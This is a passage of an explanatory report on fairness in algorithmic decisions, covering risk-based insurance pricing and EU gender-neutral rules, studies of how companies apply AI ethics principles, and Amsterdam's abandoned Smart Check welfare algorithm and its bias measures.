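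A third argument is that charging everyone the same price can be inefficient. Geruso (2017), in *Demand heterogeneity in insurance markets*, used claims data from a health plan and found that demand for insurance differed strikingly between men and women with the same medical risk, and between younger and older people with the same risk. A single price can therefore lead some people to choose more cover than is worth its cost to them and others to choose too little. Geruso treats this as a trade-off between efficiency and equity, so the finding doesn't settle which should take priority.

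### Arguments for pooling

Much risk is unchosen, and a luck egalitarian would say that nobody should pay more for having inherited a disease. That is a good reason for somebody to help people with inherited diseases, but it does not show that the help should come from whoever happens to buy the same kind of insurance.

Pooling also keeps cover affordable for people at high risk. In car insurance this matters to others too, because a driver who cannot afford cover may be unable to compensate anyone he injures. However, a poor person at low risk might be able to afford a premium of €100 but not the pooled premium of €190, so pooling can price out some of the people it is supposed to protect.

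The strongest self-interested argument for pooling is that it insures people against turning out to be high-risk. Before the 100 people know their risks, each has a one in ten chance of facing a premium of €1,000. A pooled premium costs the same on average and removes that danger, so cautious people would choose it from behind Rawls's veil of ignorance. People who know their current risk still face the danger, because someone who is healthy today may receive a diagnosis next year. But a person who expects to remain at low risk has little selfish reason to join, so keeping her in the pool takes either compulsion or solidarity.

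*How do unisex rating regulations affect gender differences in insurance premiums* (Aseervatham, Lex and Spindler, 2014) cites a survey in five European countries in which people generally accepted different premiums for different risks. They were least willing to accept sex and age as reasons for the difference.

### Can insurers separate chosen risks from unchosen ones?

Most risks are only partly chosen, which complicates the compromise of charging people for the risks they choose and pooling the rest. A nurse may drive at night, when accidents are more likely, because no bus runs after her shift, and a smoker may have become addicted at 15.

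Even complete knowledge of what causes a risk would not always tell us how to divide its cost. Suppose a person's chance of a disease is normally 1%, rises to 2% with a certain gene or with smoking, and rises to 7% with both. The gene and smoking each add one percentage point on their own, and the other four points arise only from the combination. A smoker with the gene could have avoided those four points by not smoking, but smokers without the gene never faced them, so the figures don't settle who should pay. With machine learning, insurers may not even know the causes, because a model can show that people with some habit claim more often without showing whether the habit causes the claims.

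In practice, regulators have not limited insurers to factors that people choose. Insurers commonly use age, for example. One defence is that people who live long enough pass through every age, so a driver who pays a lot at 20 can expect to pay less at 45, whereas differences between the sexes usually don't even out over a life. A summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes three grounds on which people have contested insurers' categories: that they are mere stereotypes, that they correlate with risk without causing it, or that they do cause it but society has chosen to protect people from the consequences. Better data can expose a stereotype and may help to identify a cause, but society still has to decide which causes to protect people from.

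### Test-Achats

A 2004 European Union directive banned charging men and women different premiums, but let member states exempt insurers if accurate data showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. The Belgian consumer association Test-Achats and two individuals challenged the exemption. In its *Judgment of the Court* (2011), the European Court of Justice held that the exemption conflicted with equal treatment because it had no time limit, and declared it invalid from 21 December 2012. The industry federation Insurance Europe pointed out in its *Reaction to European gender ruling* that the judges had not considered whether the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires equal premiums as such. Insurers still had to stop using sex to price new contracts, including car insurance, life insurance and annuities, as the European Commission explained in *EU rules on gender-neutral pricing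 in insurance* (2012).

Prices moved before the deadline. MoneySavingExpert (2012) published British figures from the comparison site Gocompare for 1 November and 19 December.

| Average best price for car insurance | 1 November 2012 | 19 December 2012 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All women | £748 | £932 | +25% |
| Women aged 17 or 18 | £1,910 | £2,523 | +32% |
| Men aged 17 or 18 | £3,855 | £3,460 | −10% |

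The gap between quotes for young men and young women fell by about half, from £1,945 to £937. The quotes came from one website over seven weeks, with no comparison group, so other causes may have contributed. The remaining gap may partly reflect insurers that had not yet changed their prices, or differences in the cars that men and women drove.

Proxies can also preserve part of the price gap between men and women after insurers stop using sex to set prices. Suppose a woman whose car has a small engine costs an insurer €300 a year, a large engine adds €50 and being a man adds €100. Men make up 80% of drivers with large engines but only 30% of those with small ones. An insurer that simply drops sex from its formula will charge the average cost for each engine size, which is €330 for a small engine and €430 for a large one. The surcharge for a large engine has doubled from €50 to €100 because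 it now includes part of the extra cost of insuring men.

Aseervatham and colleagues tested a method that avoids this, which the economists Pope and Sydnor had proposed. The insurer estimates its formula with sex included, then keeps the true €50 surcharge for a large engine and spreads the extra cost of male drivers over everyone. In this example the premiums would be €355 for a small engine and €405 for a large one. Insurers have little commercial reason to adopt the method, because it predicts costs less accurately than leaving sex out of the formula. They would also have to keep recording each customer's sex.

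The researchers applied both approaches to about 36,400 German car insurance contracts from 2011. Men aged 21 to 25 had been paying €129 a year more than comparable women, while women aged 71 to 75 had been paying €37 more than comparable men. For middle-aged drivers, the two approaches gave almost identical prices. For young and old drivers, other data acted as a proxy for sex when sex was removed from the pricing, with the largest effect on young women. These estimates use prices from before the ban, so they show what insurers could have done rather than what they did.

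### Did low-risk people leave?

Charging men and women the same premium should make insurance less attractive to the sex with lower expected costs. This can be tested in Germany, where some people can leave the public health system for private cover and women have higher health costs on average. Huang and Salm (2020), in *The effect of a ban on gender-based pricing on risk selection*, found that the ban made women more likely to switch to private cover relative to men. This was because men became less likely to switch after their private premiums rose strongly, while women's premiums did not fall. As a result, average risk rose in the private pool and fell in the public one, which anyone who cares mainly about solidarity in the public system might count as a benefit.

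People buying annuities behaved less predictably. Jaspersen, Richter and Soika (2015), in *On the Demand Effects of Rate Regulation*, studied 18,764 German contracts. These included a subsidised type that already had equal prices, which served as a comparison. Customers could choose a guarantee period, during which the insurer keeps paying even if the customer dies. Men are more likely to die within it, so equal pricing made the guarantee cheaper for men and more expensive for women. This gave men a reason to choose longer periods and women shorter ones, but both chose shorter ones. Jaspersen and colleagues suggest that the public's view of the new pricing might explain this, though they had no data to test it.

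Some economists doubt that adverse selection is as common as insurers fear. Cautious people may both buy more insurance and have fewer accidents, which would make a voluntary pool safer than average. The German results suggest that limits on pricing can change who buys cover, but neither study found a collapse like the one in the example of 100 people.

Genetic tests make the problem worse, because a customer may know about a serious risk that the insurer does not. In the United States, the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 bars health insurers from using genetic information to set premiums, but it does not cover life insurance. A British code of 2018 let life insurers ask about only one predictive test, for Huntington's disease, and only for policies above £500,000. The threshold protected ordinary customers while limiting how much cover someone who had tested positive could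 buy at the normal price.

### How individual have prices become?

Whether an insurer uses AI is weak evidence of how finely it sets prices. EIOPA, the European insurance authority, reports in its *Impact Assessment of Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (2025) that insurers use AI in pricing, underwriting, claims and fraud detection. But an insurer can use a complex model only to check an ordinary pricing formula.

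The Dutch insurers' association has measured premiums since 2017 because it feared that better data would make some people uninsurable. The latest edition of its *Solidariteitsmonitor* (Hoen and Schaffers, 2025) analyses nearly 3.9 million premiums for 93,657 invented customers. Its main index is the average coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the premiums divided by their mean. In the example of 100 people, the index would be zero with a pooled premium and about 1.4 with matched premiums.

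The Dutch index rose from 0.69 in 2017 to 0.85 in 2022 and then fell to 0.73 in 2025. Most of the rise and fall came from changes in which life insurers the sample included. Results differ widely between products.

| Type of cover | What mainly varies between customers | Spread of premiums, 2017 and 2025 | Refusals, 2017 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car liability | Personal traits | 0.80, 0.82 | 23%, 5% |
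| Home contents | Personal traits | 0.35, 0.46 | 7%, 6% |
| Buildings | Address | 0.26, 0.33 | 1%, 10% |
| Personal liability | Household and address | 0.26, 0.31 | 11%, 2% |
| Term life, level cover | Personal traits | 1.68, 1.94 | 44%, 41% |

Premiums now vary somewhat more from person to person, but insurers have not generally become more likely to refuse people. Buildings insurance is the main exception, and some of those refusals come from regional insurers that do not cover the whole country. Hoen and Schaffers also separated differences among the prices a single insurer charges, which may indicate less solidarity, from price differences between insurers, which mostly indicate competition. The differences within insurers grew slightly for car, home and liability insurance taken together, but shrank for life insurance.

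Hoen and Schaffers conclude that insurers' use of data does not seem to be causing problems so far. The monitor supports this only indirectly, since it does not measure how much data insurers use. Its invented customers have ages, incomes, addresses and cars, but no driving records from a phone or online shopping histories, so the monitor would probably miss prices based on such data. The invented customers also over-represent people who are hard to insure, so the monitor is better at detecting exclusion than at describing the average customer.

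Personal prices can also differ for reasons unrelated to risk. The Dutch financial regulator, the AFM, found in *Een eerlijke premie voor loyale verzekerden* (2025) that nearly half of the non-life insurers it studied earned higher profit margins from loyal customers on at least one group of products. Differences in risk did not explain these margins, so they violate actuarial fairness as clearly as they violate solidarity. In the AFM's follow-up, *Uitkomsten gesprekken margepersonalisatie* (2025), insurers agreed that such margins were undesirable and attributed them partly to welcome discounts that had run for too long.

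### The European authority's 2025 opinion

EIOPA's *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (August 2025) sets out how national supervisors should apply existing insurance law to AI. It excludes the pricing of life and health insurance for individuals, which the EU's AI Act covers separately, so it matters most for products such as car and home insurance. EIOPA expects insurers to make reasonable efforts to remove bias from their data, monitor results and give customers a way to complain, with stricter measures for systems that affect customers more.

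The opinion repeats the Commission's guidance on proxies, issued after Test-Achats. Insurers should remove a proxy unless it serves a legitimate aim and is appropriate and necessary. A car insurer may therefore use engine size, even though men tend to drive more powerful cars, but may not use a driver's height or weight. This rule determines which data an insurer may use, but not how much that data may affect the price. The insurer that charged €100 instead of €50 for a large engine could argue that it had complied.

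EIOPA also acknowledges in its opinion that measures of group fairness "could contradict" actuarial fairness. Suppose 20 of the 100 people belong to an ethnic minority, and eight of those 20 are at high risk. Premiums matched to risk would average €460 in the minority and €122.50 among everyone else. They would be perfectly calibrated but would fail any test that required equal average premiums between the two groups. The pooled premium of €190 would pass such a test. EIOPA advises insurers to treat the measures with caution and choose those that "best suit their business model", so an insurer that prefers matched premiums can choose a measure that those premiums satisfy. In 2027, two years after the opinion's publication, EIOPA will examine how national supervisors are handling AI.

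## What do organisations do with their principles, and does it change decisions?

Even when an insurer may choose its own measure of fairness, somebody has to choose it, run the test and act on the result. Most of this work happens out of public view, so researchers have studied it mainly by talking to the people who build AI systems. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 such studies, published between 2019 and August 2025. It finds that practitioners have become more aware of fairness and that many firms now test for it routinely. But the people doing the testing often lack training, suitable tools and the authority to act on what they find.

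### From a promise to a launch

Suppose a software company has promised that its products will treat people fairly, and plans to launch a tool that shortlists job applicants. The promise affects applicants only if the company works out what the promise requires of this tool, chooses a measure of fairness, tests the tool, and records and reviews the result. Somebody must also be able to stop the launch if the result is bad.

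Many companies struggle to start applying their principles, because a promise about every product gives little guidance on any one of them. More than 100 of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed found that guidelines and tools were too abstract to apply. In one of them, from 2024, Bughin surveyed more than 1,000 senior executives in the United States and Europe. Their organisations had trouble using the guidelines that large technology companies publish, largely because these did not match the stages in which teams build a system. *Moving Beyond Principles* (Burtscher and Dolata, 2026) is more specific. It analyses 60 academic, policy and industry sources and sorts the fairness practices in them by stage, by job and by how binding each one is. A company could use this scheme to make a particular engineer responsible for checking the training data before anybody builds a model. However,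 the study is based on documents, so it can't show whether teams that follow the scheme make different decisions.

To choose a measure, the company tests its tool on old applications from 1,000 men and 1,000 women, whom experienced recruiters have rated as qualified or unqualified.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified, according to recruiters | 500 | 400 |
| Shortlisted | 500 | 325 |
| Qualified and shortlisted | 400 | 260 |
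| Share of all applicants shortlisted | 50% | 32.5% |
| Share of qualified applicants shortlisted | 80% | 65% |
| Share of the shortlist that is unqualified | 20% | 20% |

The company could truthfully report that the shortlist is equally reliable for both sexes. But the impact ratio for women is 0.65, far below four-fifths, partly because the tool misses a larger share of qualified women than of qualified men. If it found 80% of the qualified women, as it does with men, 60 more of them would reach the shortlist.

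Engineers need to understand these figures to choose sensibly between them. In interview studies from 2021 to 2025, practitioners who wanted to use fairness toolkits often did not know how measures such as disparate impact and equal opportunity differ. Balayn and colleagues reported in 2023 that many practitioners applied every measure in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to argue that a model was fair. Engineers at the software company could do the same by calculating all three percentages and publishing only the last.

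Even if the team notices the gap, it may try the wrong remedy. In a 2022 study by Deng and different co-authors, participants tried to reduce bias by deleting sex from the data. That will change little if the shortlisting tool is marking applicants down for career breaks, which are a proxy for sex because women take them more often. Finding the real cause takes time, and practitioners in studies from 2024 and 2025 said that unreasonable deadlines had limited them to superficial checks. The usual toolkits don't help much, because they mostly evaluate a finished model's predictions. They also treat the recruiters' ratings as correct, even if the recruiters underrated women.

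The people who run these tests may also know less about the principles than the managers who order them. In a survey of 414 people in 43 countries, product managers and requirements analysts generally reported more familiarity with AI ethics principles than software testers did (Baldwin, Ghanavati and Wörsdörfer, 2025, *Understanding Ethical Practices in AI*). Respondents rated their own familiarity, though, so managers may have overstated theirs.

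The company might record its results in a model card, a short standard report on what a model is for and how well it works. If the card gives only the reliability of the shortlist, it will be accurate, but an employer who buys the tool won't learn about the 60 women. The card will also go out of date when engineers retrain the model, and in many firms it is unclear who has to update it. Some firms have made documentation part of employees' performance targets, which motivates people to do it. But an employee can meet such a target by filling in every box, and several studies report fears that documentation is becoming a formality.

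Good records matter more when one organisation builds a system and another uses it. For example, an employer that uses another company's hiring software has the applicants' data but can't see how the tool works. The software company knows how it works but may never find out who applied, so neither can test it properly without the other. Deng and colleagues expect this problem to grow as more firms build products on AI models they did not make.

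For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 AI ethics practitioners, many of them current or former employees of technology companies. They found that ethics reviews often took place only when a product was ready to launch, and that product teams resisted them because any correction threatened the deadline. Leaving career breaks out of the shortlisting tool might have taken an afternoon at the design stage, but a week before launch the company would have to retrain and retest the model, which could take six weeks.

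A standing board could review products earlier. In 2024 Hadley and colleagues proposed algorithm review boards, inspired by the boards that approve research on human subjects. Deng and colleagues found that such boards are still relatively rare, and that existing ones often lack clear authority, resources or a place in the development process.

For principles to change decisions, someone has to be able to say no. Ali and colleagues call the people who usually try "ethics entrepreneurs", because they act on their own initiative and have to persuade colleagues they cannot direct. One interviewee thought it risky to be "very loud about putting more brakes on" development. The risk was greater for people from marginalised backgrounds. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the working relationships the entrepreneurs relied on. In a 2025 survey by Olson and colleagues, cited by Baldwin and colleagues,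 25% of participants from marginalised groups did not feel empowered to intervene when ethical issues arose.

Companies also demanded much stronger evidence from people who wanted to change a product than from people who wanted to release it. If a recommendation might hurt a performance metric, such as how long users stay on a site, its supporters needed irrefutable figures. At the software company, a reviewer would have to prove that the tool will overlook qualified women at workplaces that haven't used it yet, while the sales manager would only need to cite the revenue that a six-week delay would lose. Some of Ali and colleagues' interviewees avoided this problem by presenting ethical problems as defects in quality. That could work here, because employers don't want a tool that misses 140 of 400 qualified women, but it would not work if the unfair version suited the customer better.

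### How far practice has changed

Some firms seem to have improved since Ali and colleagues published their findings in 2023. In the early studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, many developers had never tested a system for fairness. Others discovered bias "by happenstance", or began looking for it after a casual chat at work. Some employers told staff to focus on avoiding or responding to public scandals instead of looking for harmful bias.

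Since 2023, researchers have more often found firms with set procedures for testing, specialist staff, and teams that consider biased training data before they start building. Some developers now test routinely, especially where their employers support it. Practitioners who had barely heard of toolkits such as FairLearn a few years earlier now use them at work, and some teams have rewritten fairness checklists to fit their routines.

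The work of putting principles into practice is often short of money and staff. More than 120 of the 161 studies mention companies giving it a lower priority than building and releasing AI. Practitioners describe understaffed teams, burnout and colleagues who choose other projects because those have more resources. Startups struggling to survive can devote even less to it. In *Beyond the Algorithm*, Malone-Gawu (2025) heard similar complaints from nine practitioners, many of whom described weak enforcement of ethical standards in organisations that put speed before reflection.

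The evidence for both the progress and the complaints comes mostly from what practitioners told researchers. Interviews were the main method in 106 of the studies, with an average of 27 participants. With some overlap, 28 studies used surveys and 26 used workshops, but only two ran controlled experiments. Firms that let researchers in are probably prouder of their practices than firms that refuse. People who work on fairness also have reasons to describe their work as important and underfunded.

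Comparing early studies with later ones is also risky because they mostly involved different people. Once firms had hired fairness specialists, researchers could interview them, and specialists will naturally report more testing than ordinary developers did in 2019. Smith and colleagues, who found firms with dedicated testing procedures, had interviewed such specialists. Vaast avoided this problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. In 2023, the practitioners thought people took AI ethics more seriously than before, which is good evidence of a change in attitudes but little evidence about products.

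The review also covers some places and systems much better than others. Deng and colleagues put the share of studies with American participants at 80% in one passage and 38% in another. Only nine studies included anyone from Asia. Most of the studies were about predictive models rather than generative AI, and the reviewers call for research on companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. All nine reviewers had published studies of the kind they were reviewing, so they were partly assessing their own work.

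Interviews with developers cannot show how applicants or borrowers fared. The review excluded studies that involved only users of AI systems or only public-sector developers, such as a city testing its own welfare algorithm. Deng and colleagues report that fairness testing has become routine, meaning that people in many firms regularly do it, not that the gaps between groups have narrowed.

### What companies write down

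Documents provide evidence that does not depend on what employees tell an interviewer. Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (*Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, 2026) searched 424 articles that OpenAI had published on its website by July 2025. Only 16 contained "ethics" or a related word. The article that used such words most announced a new compliance officer, and they appeared only in his previous job title. "Safe", "safety" and similar words appeared nearly 700 times in 2024 alone.

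Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI used the word "ethics" mainly for show. They may be right, but a word count can't establish what the company did. A company could test its models for bias and call it safety work, or mention ethics on every page and test nothing. OpenAI's own research papers used ethics vocabulary more often, in 31 of the 180 publications examined, which suggests that its choice of words depends partly on the audience.

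Programmers who use AI coding agents often keep files of standing instructions on how the agent should behave. In *Ethics by Configuration*, Gao and Banyongrakkul (2026) used a language model to classify 40,079 of these files from 8,893 projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. About 39% of the files contained a statement related to an ethical principle. These statements mostly concerned accountability, transparency, privacy and reliability.

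The people protected by the principles had also changed. Public ethics frameworks are meant to protect users and society, whereas these files mainly concerned developers, maintainers and others involved in the project. At the software company, such a file might include a rule that an agent must explain every code change, but no rule about job applicants. A colleague who finds an unexplained change will complain the same day, but an applicant whom the tool overlooks will probably never know why.

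### Experiments with codes of ethics

A more direct way to test whether a written principle changes decisions is to show it to some people at random and not to others. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, did this with the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional society. They recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 American developers with at least five years' experience, and asked them to imagine that they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half read a short version of the code, with a link to the full text, and learned that it was the backbone of the company's culture. The others learned only that the company had strong ethical standards.

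The participants then considered 11 dilemmas, most of them based on questions that programmers had posted online or on well-known scandals. In one, they could copy code onto a personal drive to finish their work at home, or stay late at the office. Among the professionals, 10% of those who had seen the code of ethics and 11% of those who had not chose to take the work home. McNamara and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two groups on any dilemma, for students or professionals. The result stayed the same when they excluded students who had hardly looked at the background page.

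The experiment was too small to show that codes have no effect. With about 50 professionals in each group, the researchers had a good chance of detecting a shift in an answer only if it exceeded 25 percentage points. On one dilemma about intellectual property, 71% of the professionals who had seen the code chose the first option, compared with 50% of the others, and even that difference was not statistically significant. The control group had also heard about strong ethical standards, so the experiment compared a detailed code with a vague commitment to ethics. Participants also only reported what they would do, without pressure from a manager.

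Another dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars ran software that reduced their emissions only during official tests. None of the nineteen students who mentioned the scandal afterwards would have written such software, while students who did not mention it were significantly more willing to do so. McNamara and colleagues suggest that infamous examples might influence developers where codes do not. But the study did not randomise which students knew about the scandal, and those who follow the news may be more cautious anyway.

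Researchers have studied codes in other workplaces for much longer. Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño pooled more than 30 years of research on unethical choices at work for *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels* (2010). They found that having a code made no detectable difference by itself, but people made fewer unethical choices in organisations that enforced one. Much of this research is correlational. A firm that enforces its code may also hire more carefully and have more honest managers, so enforcement may not explain the whole difference.

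*The Deterrent Effects of Ethics Codes for Corporate Crime*, a University of Maryland dissertation, also pooled earlier studies but reached a more favourable conclusion. It found that codes had a positive effect, as did enforcement and the support of top managers. Both analyses found that enforcement helps, but they differ on what a code achieves by itself. This may be partly because managers at some firms discuss their code every month, while at others nobody reads it. In *From Symbolic to Substantive Documents*, Kaptein (2009) distinguishes these cases by treating a code's existence as only one factor, alongside others such as its content and how often the organisation communicates it.

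None of this research tested a fairness principle for AI. A large company could run a better experiment by randomly assigning product teams either to reviewers who can block a launch or to reviewers who can only advise. It could then compare how many products each group of teams changed, and whether the changes helped the people those products assess.

### The comparison with medicine

In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), Mittelstadt suggested why principles might achieve so little. He noted that AI ethics had borrowed its approach from medicine, where a few broad principles have guided practice for decades, and argued that AI development lacks four things that make this approach work in medicine.

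Doctors share an aim, the health of the patient, and have a fiduciary duty, meaning a legal obligation to put the patient's interests first. The developers of the shortlisting tool work for a company whose customers are employers, and owe no such duty to applicants. Medicine's long professional history has produced detailed norms about what a good doctor does, while AI developers come from many fields and have no equivalent tradition. Medicine also has tested ways of turning principles into decisions, such as hospital ethics committees. Doctors who ignore the rules can lose their licence or face a lawsuit, whereas developers who ignore the ACM's code can continue developing software even if they lose their membership.

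Mittelstadt concluded that it was too early to celebrate the agreement on AI principles, because it hides deep disagreements about politics and values. The later studies support much of his argument. The entrepreneurs Ali and colleagues interviewed had no recognised professional duty to cite and no power to enforce one, and practitioners still complain that they lack methods for applying principles to specific products.

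However, a shared aim may achieve less than the comparison with medicine suggests. *Beyond the principle-practice gap* (Do-Ngoc and Carmel, 2026) draws on interviews with 14 people who work on AI for combating human trafficking, including police officers, researchers, software developers and members of civil-society groups. Nearly everyone in this field wants to stop exploitation, and profit explains less of what they do than it would in a technology company. They still disagreed about what responsible action required, because they had learned to notice different problems in their professions. An investigator looks for evidence for a prosecution, while someone who supports survivors worries more about the survivors' safety.

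Some of the most important ethical choices in this field also look purely technical. Developers may treat certain phrases in escort advertisements as signs of trafficking, although the same phrases appear in advertisements for consensual sex work. A team that treats this as only a question of accuracy may never raise it at an ethics review, even though a mistake could put innocent people under surveillance. The software company made a similar choice when it let recruiters' ratings define who was qualified. Do-Ngoc and Carmel therefore object to describing the problem as a gap between principles and practice, because that assumes everyone already knows what the principles require and merely fails to do it. Their 14 interviews are too few to show how common such disagreements are, but the cases show that giving a reviewer more power won't help if nobody recognises the problem.

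Legal accountability has not solved the problem by itself either. Studies of finance, human resources and healthcare, where privacy and discrimination laws already apply, found that organisations often made fairness testing a formal requirement to signal their commitment. But they rarely gave staff systematic support or assigned people who knew how to do the tests.

Someone who accepts all four of Mittelstadt's differences can still be hopeful. Medicine did not always have licences and ethics committees, and people had to create them. Mittelstadt himself suggested licensing the developers of high-risk AI. His title claims only that principles are insufficient alone, so they may still be useful alongside other measures.

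### Are principles useless?

Munn went further in *The uselessness of AI ethics* (2022). He argued that the principles are meaningless, because people dispute what they require; isolated, because the industry and its engineers' education largely ignore ethics; and toothless, because nothing happens to a company that breaks them. He also called them a dangerous distraction, because they use up money and attention that could go to more effective work, such as auditing systems for accuracy.

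The evidence supports parts of each charge, but it does not show that principles are useless. Practitioners in one study said a Google design guide had shown them risks to customers that they had overlooked. Munn could answer that this is only their opinion, and that a practical guide differs from a principle. The claim about distraction is harder to assess because it depends on the assumption that a company that stopped writing principles would spend the money on audits. The studies of practitioners suggest that building and selling products would usually take priority.

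Defenders reply that principles at least supply shared terms. An engineer, a lawyer and a designer who all work for a company with a fairness policy have a reason to discuss the 60 missing women and a word to start with. But the word helps them only a little, because each may mean something different by it. Numerous studies found that engineers struggled to explain the results of fairness tests to other staff, while people with backgrounds in law or ethics struggled to turn policies into instructions for engineers. More specific documents can help. In 2024 Bogucka and colleagues worked with developers and compliance specialists to design a template for assessing an AI system's impact that had to fit the way they work.

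A second reply is that a published principle gives employees grounds for challenging their employer. A reviewer who objects to the shortlisting tool can ask managers to keep the company's own promise, which is easier than asking them to adopt her personal morality. McNamara and colleagues mention earlier work that lists, as one benefit of a code, that it gives people a reason to refuse unethical tasks. But Deng and colleagues collected the arguments that practitioners thought would persuade their managers, and these were mainly about reducing the effort involved, long-term profit and reputation, customer demand, and regulation. A promise may strengthen the argument about reputation, because breaking it in public is embarrassing, but it gives employees much less leverage if nobody outside the company is likely to find out.

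The third reply is that principles can be a first step towards law. Voluntary statements can give legislators a vocabulary and let companies practise before compliance becomes compulsory. Practitioners told researchers that even the prospect of regulation had helped them get staff and money. Laws also seem to influence which principles people learn. Deng and colleagues found that Europeans were consistently more aware of responsible AI and often credited EU rules. Baldwin and colleagues, however, found Europeans less familiar than North Americans with most principles, the exceptions being data protection, the right to privacy and the EU's AI Act. Both results make sense if Europeans know most about the subjects their laws cover.

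Sceptics can answer that companies may adopt the outward signs of a principle and keep their old practices, even after it becomes law. Deng and colleagues cite the sociologist Lauren Edelman's work on how American employers responded to laws against discrimination. Firms set up human resources procedures, and courts sometimes accepted these as evidence of good faith even when the firms' practices had not changed. Something similar may be starting with AI, as firms create committees and fill in model cards. To prevent this, the reviewers want regulators to make companies justify their trade-offs and show how they acted on the risks they found. A regulator would learn more by asking the software company which launches it has delayed because of a fairness test than by asking only for a model card.

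## What happened when Amsterdam tried to build a fair welfare algorithm?

In November 2023 Amsterdam abandoned Smart Check, a model for selecting welfare applications for closer review, because officials could not rule out that it discriminated. They had worked on it since 2019. The city let outsiders examine the work, which few public bodies do. For *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, reporters for Lighthouse Reports obtained the model's code and wrote tests, which city staff ran on confidential records. The staff then sent back the totals, which the reporters had to trust. The city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results, but the reporters saw no sign that anyone had altered the figures.

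### The design

Earlier Dutch systems had done serious harm. The national government used risk profiles to look for fraud in childcare benefits, and over six years officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amsterdam's officials believed they had learned from such cases, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

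When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker checks the application and can pass it to the city's investigators. The investigators may ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit her home unannounced, which can delay her payments. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The Smart Check algorithm would take over the caseworker's first screening. The city wanted it to send fewer people for investigation, find problems in a larger share of them, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. One internal document projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer people facing debt collection, since people who receive too much welfare may have to pay it back.

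The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, using 15 features, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of recorded addresses. The designers left out sex and nationality, as well as postcodes, which can act as a proxy for ethnicity. They chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that adds up separate contributions from the features, so staff can see what raised a person's score. An application that scored above 0.56 went to an employee who judged whether it needed investigating. If so, a second employee investigated and a third made the decision, according to the city's *Researchworthiness* entry in the Algorithm Register, the Dutch government's public list of algorithms.

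### The welfare recipients' objection

Amsterdam consulted its data protection officer, a municipal privacy commission and the consultancy Deloitte about Smart Check, and all of them approved. The Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 people that included welfare recipients and organisations that represented them, opposed it. City staff presented Smart Check to the council in late 2021 and met with the council twice more. In March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued".

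Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research website, summarises the council's reasons. The council considered it discriminatory to treat age as a sign of possible fraud. It also objected that the city was processing a great deal of personal data to find a small number of irregularities, and was using algorithms on residents without enough transparency or democratic control. The council put fraud at about 3% of applications and called the model disproportionate.

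The designers responded by using fewer features and removing age. This addressed the complaint about age, but the council had objected to the project itself, which went ahead. Anke van der Vliet, a council member who had campaigned for women on welfare since the 1970s, said that "everyone was against it". Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that any version would have persuaded the council, because its members were afraid of another scandal.

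Elected politicians had even less say. The city council learned about Smart Check only in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to begin. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, felt that officials were informing councillors rather than asking them to decide.

### The first bias test

To test for bias, the city chose to compare each group's false positive share, the share of all people in the group who are wrongly flagged. Being investigated without cause can be frightening, and officials wanted to spread that burden evenly. They rejected the false discovery rate, the share of flags that are wrong, because they thought it concerned the model's efficiency more than its effect on vulnerable groups. The false positive share is also easier to calculate than the false positive rate, because the city only has to check the people the model flags. The false positive rate also requires knowing how many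 of the people it doesn't flag had made no mistake.

The city then ran the model on applications from 2021 and 2022, without consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality about 30% more often than Dutch people, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. Men were 14% more likely than women to be wrongly flagged. The city also tested its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do before they replace people with a model. The caseworkers were biased in the opposite direction, wrongly investigating women more often than men and Dutch people more often than others.

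Lighthouse Reports calculated four measures for the original model.

| Measure | Non-Dutch | Dutch | Group that fares worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% | Non-Dutch |
| False discovery rate | 33.33% | 39.60% | Dutch |
| False positive share | 17.68% | 13.70% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% | Non-Dutch |

Differences in base rates, the share of each group who needed investigating, help to explain why the measures disagree. We can calculate them from the table. Dividing the false positive share by the false positive rate gives the share who did not need investigating, which is 17.68 ÷ 43.88, or 40%, for non-Dutch applicants and 13.70 ÷ 25.86, or 53%, for Dutch applicants. The base rates are therefore about 60% and 47%. The next table applies the percentages to 1,000 people from each group, with rounding.

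| | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Needed investigating | 597 | 470 |
| Did not need investigating | 403 | 530 |
| Correctly flagged | 354 | 209 |
| Wrongly flagged | 177 | 137 |

The relative gap between the groups was widest on the false positive rate, because non-Dutch applicants received more wrong flags and fewer of them had made no errors. But they also received many more correct flags, which made each flag more reliable. Both groups could therefore complain. A flag was weaker evidence against a Dutch applicant than against a non-Dutch one, but non-Dutch applicants who had made no errors were 1.7 times as likely to be flagged as Dutch applicants who had made none. The difference in base rates accounts for nearly all of that ratio, which would still have been 1.67 if the model had caught the same share of real problems in both groups and its flags had been equally reliable.

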